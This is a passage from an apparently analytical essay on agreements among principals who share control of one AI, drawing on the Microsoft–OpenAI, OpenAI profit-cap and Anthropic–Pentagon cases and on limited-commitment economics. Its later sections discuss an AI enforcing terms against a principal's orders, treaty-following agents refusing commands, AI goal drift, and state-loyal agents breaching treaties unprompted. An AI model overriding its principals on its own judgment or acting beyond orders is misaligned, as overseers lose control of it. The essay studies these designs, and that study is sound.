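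By then the balance of power had shifted towards OpenAI. Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in it, and OpenAI planned to buy a large amount of computing capacity based on Amazon's chips. According to Directions on Microsoft, Microsoft hinted it might dispute the arrangement but took no legal action. The April terms gave both sides some certainty. OpenAI could use any cloud and knew the most it would owe, while Microsoft stopped sharing its own revenue with OpenAI and would keep receiving payments even if AGI were declared.

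This is the closest of the three cases to a control agreement, because two parties held rights over the same AI systems and those rights depended on a future observation. But the companies cancelled their bet before either had lost it, as Alice and Bob could have done before the robot saw the cake, so the case doesn't show whether Microsoft would have accepted being cut off.

It does show that such a clause can cause trouble for years without taking effect. Under Critch's rule, priority moves a little with each observation, whereas here much depended on a single judgement about a vague term. As that judgement seemed to get closer, each company had more to gain from settling the matter beforehand.

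### OpenAI's cap on investor returns

In 2019, OpenAI made another promise that would matter only if it became extraordinarily successful. It had been a nonprofit, but it needed billions of dollars for computing. *OpenAI LP* (OpenAI, 2019) introduced a "capped-profit" company that could take investors' money but would limit their returns. The cap for the first round was 100 times the investment, so somebody who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. Anything above the caps would belong to the nonprofit, which also controlled the company.

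OpenAI negotiated the profit caps with each investor and expected them to fall in later rounds. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, an online forum post, reports that Altman described the multiple as "single digits now" in 2021. OpenAI also warned in its 2019 post that "we may update our implementation as the world changes".

The cap resembled the insurance deal more than the bet on the colour. Investors would have to hand over the excess only after they had become very rich. Few of them can have expected to reach the limit, so they gave up little by agreeing to it at the time. Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, pointed out in a July 2019 email quoted by GeekWire that the cap was larger than 90% of public companies. She doubted that it was "terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic", and thought Microsoft would make its real money by selling cloud services.

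Within six years, returns large enough to reach the limit had become plausible. Microsoft had invested about $13 billion by early 2023. Bloomberg Government's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reports that the company's planning documents from that time, which came out in court, set a target return of $92 billion. After the 2025 restructuring, Microsoft's uncapped stake was worth about $135 billion, more than the $100 billion that The Information had given as the maximum for all the earliest investors together. The comparison is rough, since a stake's market value is not the same as profits paid out, but an investor with a cap now had good reason to want it removed.

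Altman announced the change in a May 2025 letter (OpenAI, 2025). He wrote that the capped structure had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not in a world with many strong competitors. He also expected to need hundreds of billions of dollars, and perhaps eventually trillions. The Information gives a more immediate motive. According to OpenAI, converting to ordinary stock would satisfy a commitment it had made the previous autumn to investors including SoftBank, and removing the caps also reopened the possibility of selling shares to the public.

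The restructuring closed in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. It received 26% of the shares, worth about $130 billion, in place of all returns above the caps, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.

Whether this was a good exchange for the nonprofit depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. Suppose, for simplicity, that the old rules entitled investors and employees to the first $500 billion and the nonprofit to the rest.

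| Total value to divide | Nonprofit's share with the caps | Nonprofit's share with 26% of the stock |
|---|---|---|
| $400 billion | 0 | $104 billion |
| $600 billion | $100 billion | $156 billion |
| $1 trillion | $500 billion | $260 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.5 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

The two are equal when the total is 500/0.74, or about $676 billion. The nonprofit does better with the stock below that total and better with the caps above it. Changing the $500 billion figure moves this point but not the pattern. The nonprofit gave up most of the value in the best outcomes for a secure share in the more ordinary ones. Someone who thought OpenAI would do moderately well could sincerely call this an improvement. But OpenAI said in 2019 that if it succeeded, it expected to create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe investors and staff. In that case, the nonprofit lost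 heavily by the change.

Under another term, the Foundation recovers part of its loss by receiving additional stock if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. If the starting point is the October 2025 valuation of $500 billion and no new shares are issued, the company would have to be worth over $5 trillion. OpenAI calls the additional stock "significant" but gives no figure.

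Nobody had to break a contract to remove the cap. The nonprofit's board approved the terms unanimously, on the advice of independent financial advisers, and Microsoft consented as part of its own deal. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states, could have objected. In May OpenAI had dropped earlier plans to end the nonprofit's control, a decision it attributed to talks with them and others. In October the California Attorney General (2025) signed a memorandum that lists OpenAI's commitments, and agreed in it not to oppose the restructuring.

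Elon Musk, who had given OpenAI about $38 million in its early years, sued over its turn towards profit. An advisory jury sided with OpenAI in May 2026. The judge adopted the verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates* on the trial.

Investors had the leverage because OpenAI still needed their money. They didn't have to sue or threaten anyone, since they could decline to invest in the next round. The nonprofit controlled the company, but to resist the investors it would have had to turn down capital that the company's leaders considered essential. The public was supposed to benefit from profits above the cap on investors' returns, but it had no vote. The attorneys general could bargain on its behalf, and they appear to have won more on control than on money.

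A control agreement could contain a similar promise. Two states might agree that once their AI has made them both rich, it will work mainly for the rest of the world. When the time came, both might well prefer to keep the wealth, and the promise would then fail without either state repudiating it. The analogy is partial because the cap determined who would receive OpenAI's profits, not whose aims its AI systems would pursue.

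### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The third case concerns what a military customer may do with a company's AI. The US Defense Department was using Anthropic's model, Claude, when it and Anthropic fell out over the terms early in 2026. According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), the department wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", including the most sensitive military and intelligence work. Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

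Anthropic and the government wanted different limits, and when they could not agree, the government used powers it had outside the contract. President Trump ordered federal agencies to cut ties with Anthropic, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, which allows the government to exclude a supplier on security grounds. Unlike Microsoft's contract, in which AGI was supposed to move rights from one side to the other, this contract did not tie such a change to any future event.

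Anthropic could lose its defence contracts and business with other companies that work for the Pentagon, and the government could lose access to technology it wanted. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that the administration was defending the designation in court while looking for a way to adopt Mythos, Anthropic's most powerful model at the time, against cyber threats.

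The government argued that the military and its contractors could not rely on a supplier that might withdraw its product at any moment because of its "ideological" views. Anthropic argued that the government was illegally retaliating against it for its position. It challenged the designation in two courts because the Pentagon had acted under two laws. One case went to a federal court in San Francisco. The other began on 9 March in the federal appeals court in Washington, because a 2018 law on government purchasing sends such complaints directly there (Hickey 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*).

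On 26 March Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked the measures before her court. She called the idea that the government could brand an American company a potential adversary in this way "Orwellian", according to SiliconANGLE's *Appeals court rejects Anthropic's bid to block Pentagon blacklisting* (2026). On 8 April, however, the Washington court declined to suspend the other designation, although it accepted that Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm" in the meantime, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026).

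MeriTalk reports that, as a result, Anthropic could not win Pentagon contracts but could still work for other agencies, and that defence contractors could use Claude except in their work for the Pentagon.

Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that two of the three judges at a hearing in Washington on 19 May doubted that a court could second-guess Hegseth's judgement about security.

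In late August the California court ruled for Anthropic again and blocked the designation it was reviewing. Axios expected the government to appeal. Anthropic was still fighting the separate designation in Washington.

This case is the least like a control agreement of the three. A customer and a supplier were arguing about permitted uses, and they had not set out to combine their aims in one system. The customer was also a government, which could act under laws that did not require the supplier's consent. Anthropic's leverage was that it could refuse to supply Claude on the Pentagon's terms. The Pentagon did not get those terms, but the refusal also gave the government its argument for the designation.

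The penalty lasted longer than the theory of renegotiation might suggest. Excluding Anthropic deprived the Pentagon of models it wanted, so both sides could apparently have gained by cancelling the exclusion in return for some compromise. Yet they were still in court nearly six months later. The Pentagon may have valued the effect on other suppliers, who could see what happened to a company that insisted on limits. If so, the penalty served a purpose for the government, and a test that counted only its dealings with Anthropic would have wrongly predicted that it would give way. Each side may also have expected to win in court, which could have kept them from settling.

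The government's argument also matters for any agreement in which one party runs the AI for the others. Bob could use an off switch to get half the cake from Alice, but only by threatening to press it. The Pentagon justified its measures against Anthropic by saying that the company might withdraw its model in future. A company that hosts a shared AI for several states could also withdraw it, and a state with similar powers might act against the host before the host had broken the agreement.

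## Writing terms that the losing principal prefers to keep

OpenAI and Microsoft cancelled their bet on AGI before either had lost it. Principals who want a bet to take effect have to write terms that the loser will still prefer to keep. Whether the loser does depends on what they could get by breaking them.

### When repudiation pays

Suppose the robot has reported "red" and Bob is wondering whether to seize the cake. Let p be the probability that he succeeds, g what he gets if he does, c the penalty he suffers if he fails, and v what the agreement still offers him if he stays. Repudiation pays if

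p × g − (1 − p) × c > v

The left-hand side is the losing principal's exit payoff. If success would force an even split, his gain g is 20. If he would lose 10 by failing, and p is his chance of success, his exit payoff is 20p − 10(1 − p), or 30p − 10. The agreement gives him nothing after "red", so he should try once p exceeds one third. Most of the coffee mills delivered after prices jumped because v, the value of future business, was still high for them.

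Bob will act on his own estimate of p. If his true chance is 20%, an attempt loses him 4 on average. But if he believes it is 50%, he expects to gain 5, so he will try, and Alice may end up with a broken robot. A drafter therefore has to consider a disappointed principal's own estimate of its chances, which may be higher than an outsider's.

A drafter can satisfy the inequality by raising v or lowering the exit payoff. Economists have mostly studied raising v.

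### Weights that rise just enough

Limited-commitment theory is about finding the best agreement that nobody will ever want to leave. Thomas and Worrall (1988), in *Self-Enforcing Wage Contracts*, solved this problem for a firm and a worker who can each leave at any time and use the open labour market, where wages fluctuate. The worker dislikes risk and the firm doesn't mind it, so a steady wage would be ideal. But with a steady wage, the worker will leave if the market wage rises far enough, and the firm will dismiss the worker if it falls far enough. At each market wage, there is a range of contract wages at which both will stay in the contract. Thomas and Worrall showed that the contract wage should stay the same while it is within the current range, and otherwise change just enough to return to it.

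Suppose the contract pays 50, and the market improves until the worker would quit if paid less than 54. The wage then rises to 54. If the market later falls back and the worker would again accept 45, the wage stays at 54 as long as the firm is still willing to pay that much.

*Informal Insurance Arrangements with Limited Commitment* (Ligon, Thomas and Worrall, 2002) extended this to two households that insure each other against bad harvests. Here the households' relative weight stays fixed, as in the limited-commitment regime that Chiappori and colleagues tested on European marriages. The weight changes only when a household with a good harvest would rather keep its crop than share it, and the change lasts.

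The persistence is useful because a household that gives up food today is partly rewarded with a larger claim on later harvests, so it is willing to give more now. Ligon and colleagues compare the result to informal credit, in which neighbours may delay or forgive a repayment. They also show that the rule fits a model of two political parties whose power to divide a fixed pie fluctuates by chance. In that model, each party's share depends on its past support as well as its present strength.

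How much the parties can share depends on their patience. Kocherlakota (1996) predicts in *Implications of Efficient Risk Sharing without Commitment* that sufficiently patient people will eventually share all their risk, while less patient people will always share only part of it. Ligon and colleagues add that large enough penalties for breach make full sharing possible at any level of patience. Without penalties, people who care too little about the future cannot share at all.

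These agreements rest on the threat that cooperation ends for good if anyone breaks them, but both sides seem likely to cancel that threat later. Ligon and colleagues show that the households can replace the breakdown with whichever efficient terms are worst for the offender among those it would still accept. The other household then receives as much as it can, so it has no reason to renegotiate.

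The theory was tested on records of income and consumption from three Indian villages. It predicted consumption better than a model of full insurance did, and it could fully explain how a household's consumption responded to changes in its income. It was less successful at explaining which households consumed most on average, since wealthier households consumed less than it predicted.

Marcet and Marimon (2019), in *Recursive Contracts*, showed that in a wide class of such problems a planner can summarise its past commitments in a running variable. For an AI following this rule, that variable is the principals' current weights, so the AI need not search its whole history for old promises. It does have to store those weights, because if it worked out the best plan afresh each day from the original weights, its plan would leave out every concession it had made.

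In all these models, the party that wants to leave has just been lucky, unlike the loser of a bet. *Short-Term Momentum and Long-Term Reversal of Returns under Limited Enforceability* (Beker and Espino, 2015) combines the two problems in a model of traders who disagree about the economy and can each withdraw to live on their own income. The best self-enforcing allocation for two traders follows the odds formula until one trader's weight falls to the lowest level at which that trader would stay, and the weight falls no further.

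In the delivery example, Alice expected each delivery to be on time with probability 0.6 and Bob with probability 0.5. If Bob would leave once his weight fell below one third, Alice's lead stops at 2 to 1, however many deliveries arrive on time. A late delivery still multiplies her odds by 0.8, so three in a row bring Bob back to almost equal weight. Without the limit, her lead could have reached 19 to 1, and it would then have taken thirteen late deliveries in a row. Alice therefore gets no lasting credit for being right once Bob is at his minimum.

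This overturns the result from the markets that Blume and Easley studied, where a trader with worse beliefs eventually lost everything. In Beker and Espino's model, both traders always keep some consumption, even if one of them is permanently wrong. Beker and Espino also calibrated the model to US data to explain why stock returns tend to continue in the short run and reverse in the long run. They chose the pessimistic trader's beliefs to match the short-run pattern, and the model then matched the long-run pattern too, which it did not do when the traders agreed. This supports the model only loosely, since stock returns could follow these patterns for many other reasons.

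### Guaranteeing the loser a share

The same reasoning gives exact terms for the cake. Suppose the robot can cut the cake anywhere, and that the value of a share to either person rises evenly from 0 to 20 as the share grows from nothing to half the cake, and from 20 to 30 as it grows from half to the whole. Let d be the loser's exit payoff, and suppose it is at most 20 and the same whether Alice or Bob loses.

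The loser stays if the agreement provides a utility of d, which takes d/40 of the cake. The winner gives up that much from the less valuable half, where a whole cake's worth would be worth only 20, and so gets 30 − d/2. At signing, each expects

0.9 × (30 − d/2) + 0.1 × d = 27 − 0.35d

| Exit payoff of the loser | Loser's share of the cake | Winner's utility | Expected by each at signing |
|---|---|---|---|
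| 0 | none | 30 | 27 |
| 5 | 12.5% | 27.5 | 25.25 |
| 10 | 25% | 25 | 23.5 |
| 15 | 37.5% | 22.5 | 21.75 |
| 20 | 50% | 20 | 20 |

With an exit payoff of 10, Alice and Bob can still keep half of the gain the bet offered over an even split, but with an exit payoff of 20, they cannot bet at all.

The guarantee seems like a large sacrifice to them because each is 90% sure of being the one who has to provide it. Someone who thought red and green equally likely would value the bet at 15 + 0.25d for each person, and so would think a larger guarantee made both better off. A mediator may be able to use this. The principals will probably regard a minimum share as a sacrifice, but if either of them has been overconfident, it protects that person against losing and requires them to give up less than they expect.

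After "red", Critch and Russell's rule leaves Bob with a weight of 0.1. The robot still gives him nothing unless his weight is at least half the other principal's, or one third of the total. To guarantee him 10, the agreement has to raise his weight from 0.1 to one third of the total. One way is to add 0.35 to his weight and leave hers at 0.9, for a ratio of 0.45 to 0.9. This is the same 0.35 as in the formula above, because the amount added to the loser's weight measures how much is given up for each unit of the guarantee.

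Lifting the weight to exactly one third is not quite enough, because the robot is then indifferent between giving Bob nothing, half the cake or anything in between. Cole and Kubler (2011), in *Recursive Contracts, Lotteries and Weakly Concave Pareto Sets*, point out that Marcet and Marimon's method fails in such cases, where the line of best attainable payoffs has a straight stretch. In their solution, the planner holds a lottery between the two ends of the stretch and remembers the result.

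If Bob's exit payoff is 10, the lottery would be a fair coin toss between splitting the cake evenly and giving Alice all of it. Bob's expected payoff is then 10 and Alice's is 25, the same as if Bob received a quarter of the cake. But if Bob loses the toss and can still act, he gets 0 by keeping the agreement and 10 by repudiating it. The lottery therefore works only if the robot hands over the cake before he can respond to the result. Writing Bob's quarter share into the agreement is safer.

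Minimum shares work less well for other complications. Some decisions can't be divided, such as which of two cities will host a laboratory, so the loser needs other compensation. Bob's exit payoff may also rise after signing, for instance because he learns to build his own AI, and the quarter that once kept him in the agreement will then be too small. A drafter can tie the guarantee to regular estimates of the exit payoffs, but this gives each principal a reason to exaggerate. If the agreement accepts an inflated figure for Bob, each extra unit raises his expected utility by 0.1 and lowers Alice's by 0.45.

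Principals may prefer to cap what either can lose, which doesn't require estimating what either would get by leaving. In *Bilateral Risk Sharing with Heterogeneous Beliefs and Exposure Constraints*, Boonen and Ghossoub analyse contracts between two parties who disagree about the odds and face fixed limits on their exposure to risk. They find the Pareto optimal contracts by maximising one party's utility while requiring that the other gets enough to take part. But even a contract that is Pareto optimal within such limits is not self-enforcing if the limits allow losses that would make a party leave.

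### Many bets instead of one

If the AI will divide many cakes over the years, the prospect of later ones may keep Bob from fighting over the first, depending on how his weight in the AI's decisions changes in between.

Under Critch and Russell's rule, Alice has 90% of the weight after one red cake. If the second cake is also red, she gets all of it. If it is green, the weights become equal again and the robot splits it. Bob is 90% sure the second cake will be green, so he expects 0.9 × 20 = 18 from it. He would get 20 if they had no agreement and split the cake, so his expected payoff gives him no reason to stay in the agreement.

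Suppose instead that the agreement resets the weights before each cake, so that each one is a separate bet. Bob then expects 27 from every later cake. If he can be certain of winning half of the present one by repudiating, but they will then split all later cakes evenly, he gains 20 now and gives up 7 each time afterwards. Let q be the chance, after each cake, that there will be another. The expected number of later cakes is q/(1 − q), so Bob stays if

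7 × q/(1 − q) ≥ 20

which requires q to be at least 20/27, or about 74%. No guaranteed share is necessary. Resetting the weights costs little: over two cakes, each principal expects 54 from separate bets and 54.9 from the policy that carries the weights forward.

The series must not have a known end unless there is also a penalty for breach. If the parties knew which cake was last, Bob would certainly fight over it, so they would split it evenly. He would then have nothing to lose by fighting over the cake before it, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier cake, back to the first. Ligon and colleagues note that a penalty for breach prevents this.

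Separate bets protect Bob against bad luck much better than against being wrong. If he loses cake after cake, he will presumably start to doubt that 90% of them are green. Even with a 95% chance of another cake each time, he will want to leave once his estimate falls below about 70%. Alice and Bob would do better to agree in advance to stop betting when their forecasts converge. Separate bets also fail if one decision is worth more than all the later ones together, which could well be true of the decisions that states most want to control.

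### Collateral

Collateral is something valuable that a principal deposits at signing and forfeits by repudiating. Suppose Bob's chance of success is two thirds, which gives him an exit payoff of 10. A deposit worth 10 reduces that payoff to zero if he forfeits it whenever he repudiates.

A deposit deters repudiation much less if a party that repudiates successfully also gets its deposit back. Bob would then lose his only one time in three, so it would have to be worth 30 to have the same effect. He could easily recover it if the parties lodged their deposits with the company that hosts the AI and he planned to seize that company's data centre. Two states would do better to place their deposits in a third country that neither can coerce.

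*Dynamic Risk Sharing with Prepayment* (Karaivanov, 2026) calculates how much a deposit can achieve in an insurance deal. An insurance platform that always keeps its promises covers people whose incomes vary. A customer who has had a good year would rather keep the money than pay the premium, so the platform collects part of the premium before anyone's income is known. In a bad year, the customer gets that part back in the payout.

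Suppose a customer earns 50 or 150 with equal probability, values consumption by its logarithm and counts next year's utility at half of this year's. Full insurance would give the customer 100 to spend every year, but in a good year the customer would have to hand over 50 and would rather drop the insurance. By Karaivanov's condition, a prepayment of about 35 is enough to prevent this, because a customer who quits in a good year loses the prepayment, has only 115 to spend that year and has no insurance afterwards. A smaller prepayment doesn't make full insurance possible but is still better than no prepayment.

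Prepayment achieves nothing if the platform cannot see what customers earn. They pay the same amount in advance whatever happens, so prepaying does not change whether they gain by falsely reporting a bad year. Collateral can stop a principal from leaving a control agreement, but for the same reason it does not discourage the principal from misreporting its beliefs.

Collateral is also harder to arrange for a bet than for insurance, because the loser has no new income and can only forfeit what he already owned. Since neither principal expects to lose, both have to tie up wealth from the start, and some will not have enough. *Belief Disagreements and Collateral Constraints* (Simsek 2012) studies optimists with limited wealth who have to borrow from pessimists to back their own views. A small company that is right about a technology may be in a similar position, and large collateral requirements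 would then favor whoever is richer.

According to Ligon and colleagues, savings let principals post a bond but also make life outside the agreement more comfortable, and the second effect can outweigh the first.

### Who gets paid first

Bob can seize only what the robot has not yet irreversibly handed over. If Alice has already eaten half the cake by the time he can act, he wins half of the rest if he succeeds, which is worth 10 to him instead of 20. With a two-thirds chance of success and a penalty of 10 for failure, his expected payoff from leaving the agreement falls from 10 to 3.3, and a twelfth of the cake is enough to make him stay.

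Giving the loser his share early has the opposite effect. Suppose Bob receives his guaranteed quarter immediately and will keep it whatever he does next. If he fights and wins, he gains another quarter, worth 10, and if he fights and fails, he loses 10. At the same odds he expects to gain 3.3, so he fights. If the robot had held back the quarter until the danger had passed, he would have had to give it up to fight, and he would have stayed in the agreement.

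*Optimal Insurance with Limited Commitment in a Finite Horizon* (Jeon, Koo and Park, 2019) describes a similar pattern in long contracts between an insurer that keeps its word and a customer who may leave. In earlier work on contracts without an end date, the best payments start far below what they would be if the customer could promise to stay, then rise each time the customer's own income reaches a new high. The paper extends this analysis to contracts that expire.

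In a control agreement, this suggests delivering the winner's share first and the loser's last. But once Alice has her three quarters, she will be tempted to take Bob's quarter too, which would be worth another 5 to her. The parties can limit both temptations by alternating small deliveries, so that neither ever has much to gain by stopping.

Irreversible transfers also make mistakes permanent. If a faulty sensor made the robot misread the colour, Alice can't return a cake she has eaten. A drafter who allows time for checks also gives Bob that time to act.

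### Lowering exit payoffs

The table compares several changes, starting from a two-thirds chance of success, a gain of 20 and a penalty of 10. It assumes that each change would apply equally to Alice if she lost.

| Change to the agreement | Loser's exit payoff | Loser's guaranteed share | Expected by each at signing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 25% | 23.5 |
| Penalty for failure rises from 10 to 25 | 5 | 12.5% | 25.25 |
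| Chance of success falls to one half | 5 | 12.5% | 25.25 |
| Deposit of 6, forfeited in any case | 4 | 10% | 25.6 |
| Winner receives half the cake first | 3.3 | 8.3% | 25.8 |

Before the colour is known, both principals gain from each of these changes. A penalty that works costs nothing to operate because nobody incurs it, but the winner must be willing to carry it out. Reducing the chance that someone succeeds in breaking the agreement usually means guards, backups or several keys, which cost money. The parties could also let the AI defend the agreement, though that raises other problems.

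Principals rarely start from equal positions. Suppose Alice is a powerful state whose exit payoff is 18 if she loses, while Bob's is 0. If the agreement gives each loser only their exit payoff, Alice expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 18 = 28.8, while Bob expects 0.9 × 21 = 18.9. He would rather split the cake evenly and get 20. For him to accept the bet, Alice would have to offer him at least 11 after "red", and she could then expect at most 23.85. If she gave up her ability to break the agreement, both could expect 27. The stronger party may therefore gain most by weakening its own position, provided the other can verify that it has done so.

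With more than two principals, the drafter also has to consider groups that might leave together. In *Implications of Endogenous Group Formation for Efficient Risk-Sharing*, Bold criticises earlier theory for assuming that a whole village can coordinate on an agreement but that a few of its members cannot. Suppose Bob and Carol would each get 5 by leaving alone, but could build a rival AI worth 30 to them in total if they left together. An agreement that gives them 5 each will not hold, because they could get 30 between them by leaving. Among five principals there are 25 such groups to check, besides the five individuals. Failing to check a group is most dangerous if its members already work closely together, as allied states do.

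### When nobody can see who is tempted

These calculations assume that each principal knows the others' exit payoffs. In practice, a government knows better than its partners how much sanctions would hurt it, and a company knows better whether it could rebuild the AI alone. One might still expect the more reliable principals to get better terms, at least on average.

*Hidden Commitment Power is Powerless* (Li, 2026) proves that, in one natural setting, a party gains nothing from greater power to commit when others can't observe that power. A borrower offers an interest rate and an investor decides how much to lend. When the debt falls due, the borrower either repays it with interest or defaults, in which case a court seizes everything the borrower owns and gives it to the investor. Borrowers who own more lose more by defaulting, so they can credibly promise larger repayments. But only the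 borrower knows how much they own.

If investors could see a borrower's assets, a borrower with assets of 0.75 or more would offer 50% interest, raise 0.5 and earn 0.25. A borrower with assets of 0.1 could credibly offer only about 9% and would earn about 0.083. When the assets are hidden, the rich borrower can't just offer 50%, because the poor one would copy the offer and then default.

Rich and poor borrowers might both offer 50% interest, with the investor lending less to allow for defaults. In Li's example, four in five borrowers are rich and the investor lends 0.2. The rich borrower repays and earns 0.1, while the poor one defaults and earns 0.3. This arrangement is unstable because the rich borrower could offer slightly under 20% instead. An investor who believed that this borrower would repay would lend almost 0.2 at the lower rate, and the rich borrower would earn about 0.16. The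 investor ought to believe this, because only a borrower who meant to repay would make the new offer. One who planned to default would never pay the interest, so they would gain nothing from the lower rate and would get a slightly smaller loan.

Li shows that every arrangement in which some borrowers repay and others default fails in this way, so everyone has to offer the terms that the least reliable borrower would keep. The rich borrower then earns 0.083, a third of what it would have earned if assets were visible. In this example, the poor borrower and the investor are also worse off than under the arrangement that collapsed.

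Disclosure is therefore useful only if it rules out the worst case. Li applies this to credit ratings, which sort borrowers into bands. Everyone in a band borrows on the terms that suit its least reliable member, so evidence that improves the average without excluding that member does not change those terms.

The cake calculation leads to a similar rule more directly, because there the loser must never leave. If the loser's exit payoff could be anything up to 16 and nobody can tell what it is, the agreement has to guarantee 16, and each principal expects only 21.4 at signing. An inspection that rules out everything above 10 raises that expected payoff to 23.5. Li's result is more surprising because the investor would have accepted some risk of default, and the market still ended up with the terms for the worst borrower.

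The result may not carry over to principals who will deal with each other for years. Li's borrower and investor meet once, and the proof depends on the investor drawing the right conclusion from an unexpected offer. Earlier papers on repeated relationships found that private information about a party's reliability affects the best contract. Li suggests that the difference may come from the repetition or from how outcomes were selected in those papers. Principals who share an AI could be in either situation. Two companies that run a logistics system together can build a record of kept promises, but two states that expect a single decisive moment may have no such record when it comes. For those states, the most valuable inspection is one that can rule out a partner's secret ability to leave.

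## Having the AI enforce the agreement

Deposits and minimum shares give the loser a reason to stay. The parties could instead have the AI carry out the terms even if the loser later objects. After "red", Bob would order the robot to stop, but it would give Alice the cake anyway.

Having the AI enforce the agreement is most attractive where no court can help. *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* notes that common-law courts typically don't enforce contracts over future income, so some bargains about the wealth that AI may create would need AI systems to arbitrate and enforce them. Two states are even less likely to find a court that both will obey.

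*The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, an essay from Forethought, a group that studies the long-run effects of AI, describes how decision-makers might set up such an enforcer. They would align an AI with a constitution, so that it understood the text and aimed to enforce it, and then give it the power to do so. If only one of these steps succeeds, the AI may be too weak to stop Bob, or it may be powerful but pursue something that neither signatory intended.

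### Keeping the record and the goal

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, argue that lasting enforcement is technically feasible. They assume that AI can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human, and ask whether an institution run by such systems could pursue a fixed set of goals for millions of years. An agreement to share control doesn't need to last nearly that long, but it could fail for similar reasons.

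If an institution keeps several copies of its terms and follows the majority, the chance of an error falls very quickly as it adds copies. If each copy has a 1% chance of corruption in a given year, the chance that most of them are corrupt is about 1 in 3,400 with three copies and about 1 in 100,000 with five. This holds only if the copies fail independently, so the parties should keep them in different places.

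Besides the text of the agreement, an AI that follows Critch's rule needs a record of the utility scales, the probabilities each principal stated at signing, everything it has observed since, and each principal's current weight. It also needs some way to decide cases that nobody foresaw. Finnveden and colleagues point out that we can no longer ask the people who wrote the Bible about the dilemmas that new technologies raise. Signatories could do better by discussing many borderline cases with an AI before they sign, then storing that AI. When an unforeseen case came up, the parties would start a fresh copy and ask it to judge.

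An AI that has always enforced the agreement faithfully might stop doing so, because as it learns, its goals may shift or it may come to interpret a word in the agreement differently. Finnveden and colleagues suggest often resetting systems to a state that people have tested thoroughly, and having copies that have learned little supervise those that have learned a lot. For an important decision, the institution could consult several fresh copies and present the evidence to each in a different order. If their verdicts depend on the order, something other than the agreement's terms is affecting them.

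A control agreement complicates the resets, because some of what the AI has learned is part of the agreement. If a reset also restored the opening weights, it would give Bob back all the priority he had lost. The operators therefore have to leave the current weights out of any reset.

Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to align advanced AI reliably. They argue that enforcement requires solving only an easier version of the problem, because AI at about the human level would be enough and an institution without rivals could take the time for slow, expensive checks. They think such an institution could more likely than not eliminate nearly all the drift it wanted to eliminate, but they are less sure of this than of their claim about storage.

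Their argument about resisting displacement depends on the much stronger assumption that the institution already has uncontested military and economic dominance. It could then use loyal AI systems for every essential job, so no general or engineer could bring it down by refusing to work. It could also watch anybody who might build a dangerous weapon or a competing institution. In their scenario, most of the world's economic and military powers have agreed to set up the institution. Two rival states that share an AI in one data centre are far from this position. Their AI would depend on them for chips and electricity, and if it stopped depending on them, it might no longer need to obey them.

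Finnveden and colleagues speculate that groups with different values could jointly design AI systems that embody a compromise, then give those systems the power to enforce it. They discuss whether this is possible but say little about how likely it is.

### Agents that obey a treaty

*Treaty-Following AI* makes a more modest proposal, in which each state would run its own AI agents, systems that plan and act with little supervision. The agents would follow the state's orders unless an order would breach a designated treaty. Such a treaty limits what the agents may do, whereas an aggregation rule tells one AI how to weigh several principals' aims. Alice's robot would still work for Alice, but if the treaty entitled Bob to a quarter of the cake, the robot would refuse to take the whole cake.

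The proposal is partly a response to how hard it is to enforce promises to share benefits. A state that lags in AI might agree not to race if the leader promises it part of the later gains. But by the time the gains arrive, the leader may be so far ahead that it can ignore the promise. Suppose the leader has promised 20 out of gains of 100. At signing, the other state could make it lose 30 by cutting off chip supplies, so the leader loses less by keeping the promise than by breaking it. Ten years later the leader makes its own chips, and the other state could make it lose only 5. The leader would now be 15 better off if it kept everything.

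This deal is a form of insurance, and the side that wins no longer needs the other. If the leader's economy runs on AI agents that will not help it withhold the 20, the leader has to replace them before it can default. That takes time and may alert the other state. *Treaty-Following AI* suggests that states could use such agents to make "nearly irrevocable commitments" to share. However, the treaty would have to count inaction as a breach, because an agent that only refuses forbidden orders may never send the payment.

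AI agents that are loyal only to their state might also breach a treaty without orders because doing so helps it. Other governments could not tell this from a breach that officials had secretly ordered, so a state that meant to keep its word would struggle to prove it. Human officials provide some protection because they may refuse an order, leak it or fear prosecution.

O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, report a similar argument about domestic law. Immunity rules and pardons already make it hard to punish governments for past abuses, and the threat of prison does not deter an AI agent. Building government AI agents to refuse illegal orders may therefore be better. Most workshop participants accepted that the threat of liability would restrain a government's AI agents less than its human ones, though they disagreed about private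 companies.

*Treaty-Following AI* describes how an agent could check a proposed action:

1. It looks for treaty provisions that the action might breach.
2. It works out the plausible readings of those provisions.
3. If the text is unclear, it consults other relevant law or a tribunal's rulings.
4. It estimates how likely the action is to be a breach, and refuses if the risk is higher than the treaty allows.

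The permitted risk per action must depend on how often the agent acts. If the limit is 10% per action and the agent takes 20 actions, each with an independent 8% risk of breaching the agreement, the chance of at least one breach is 1 − 0.92²⁰, or about 81%. The parties may need to limit the total risk over a year as well as the risk of each action.

### How the AI reads the terms

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets the default rules for reading treaties. An interpreter gives words their ordinary meaning, in good faith, in their context and in light of the treaty's purpose. The interpreter also considers later agreements between the states, their later practice and other relevant international law. If the meaning is still unclear, the interpreter may consult the records of the negotiations.

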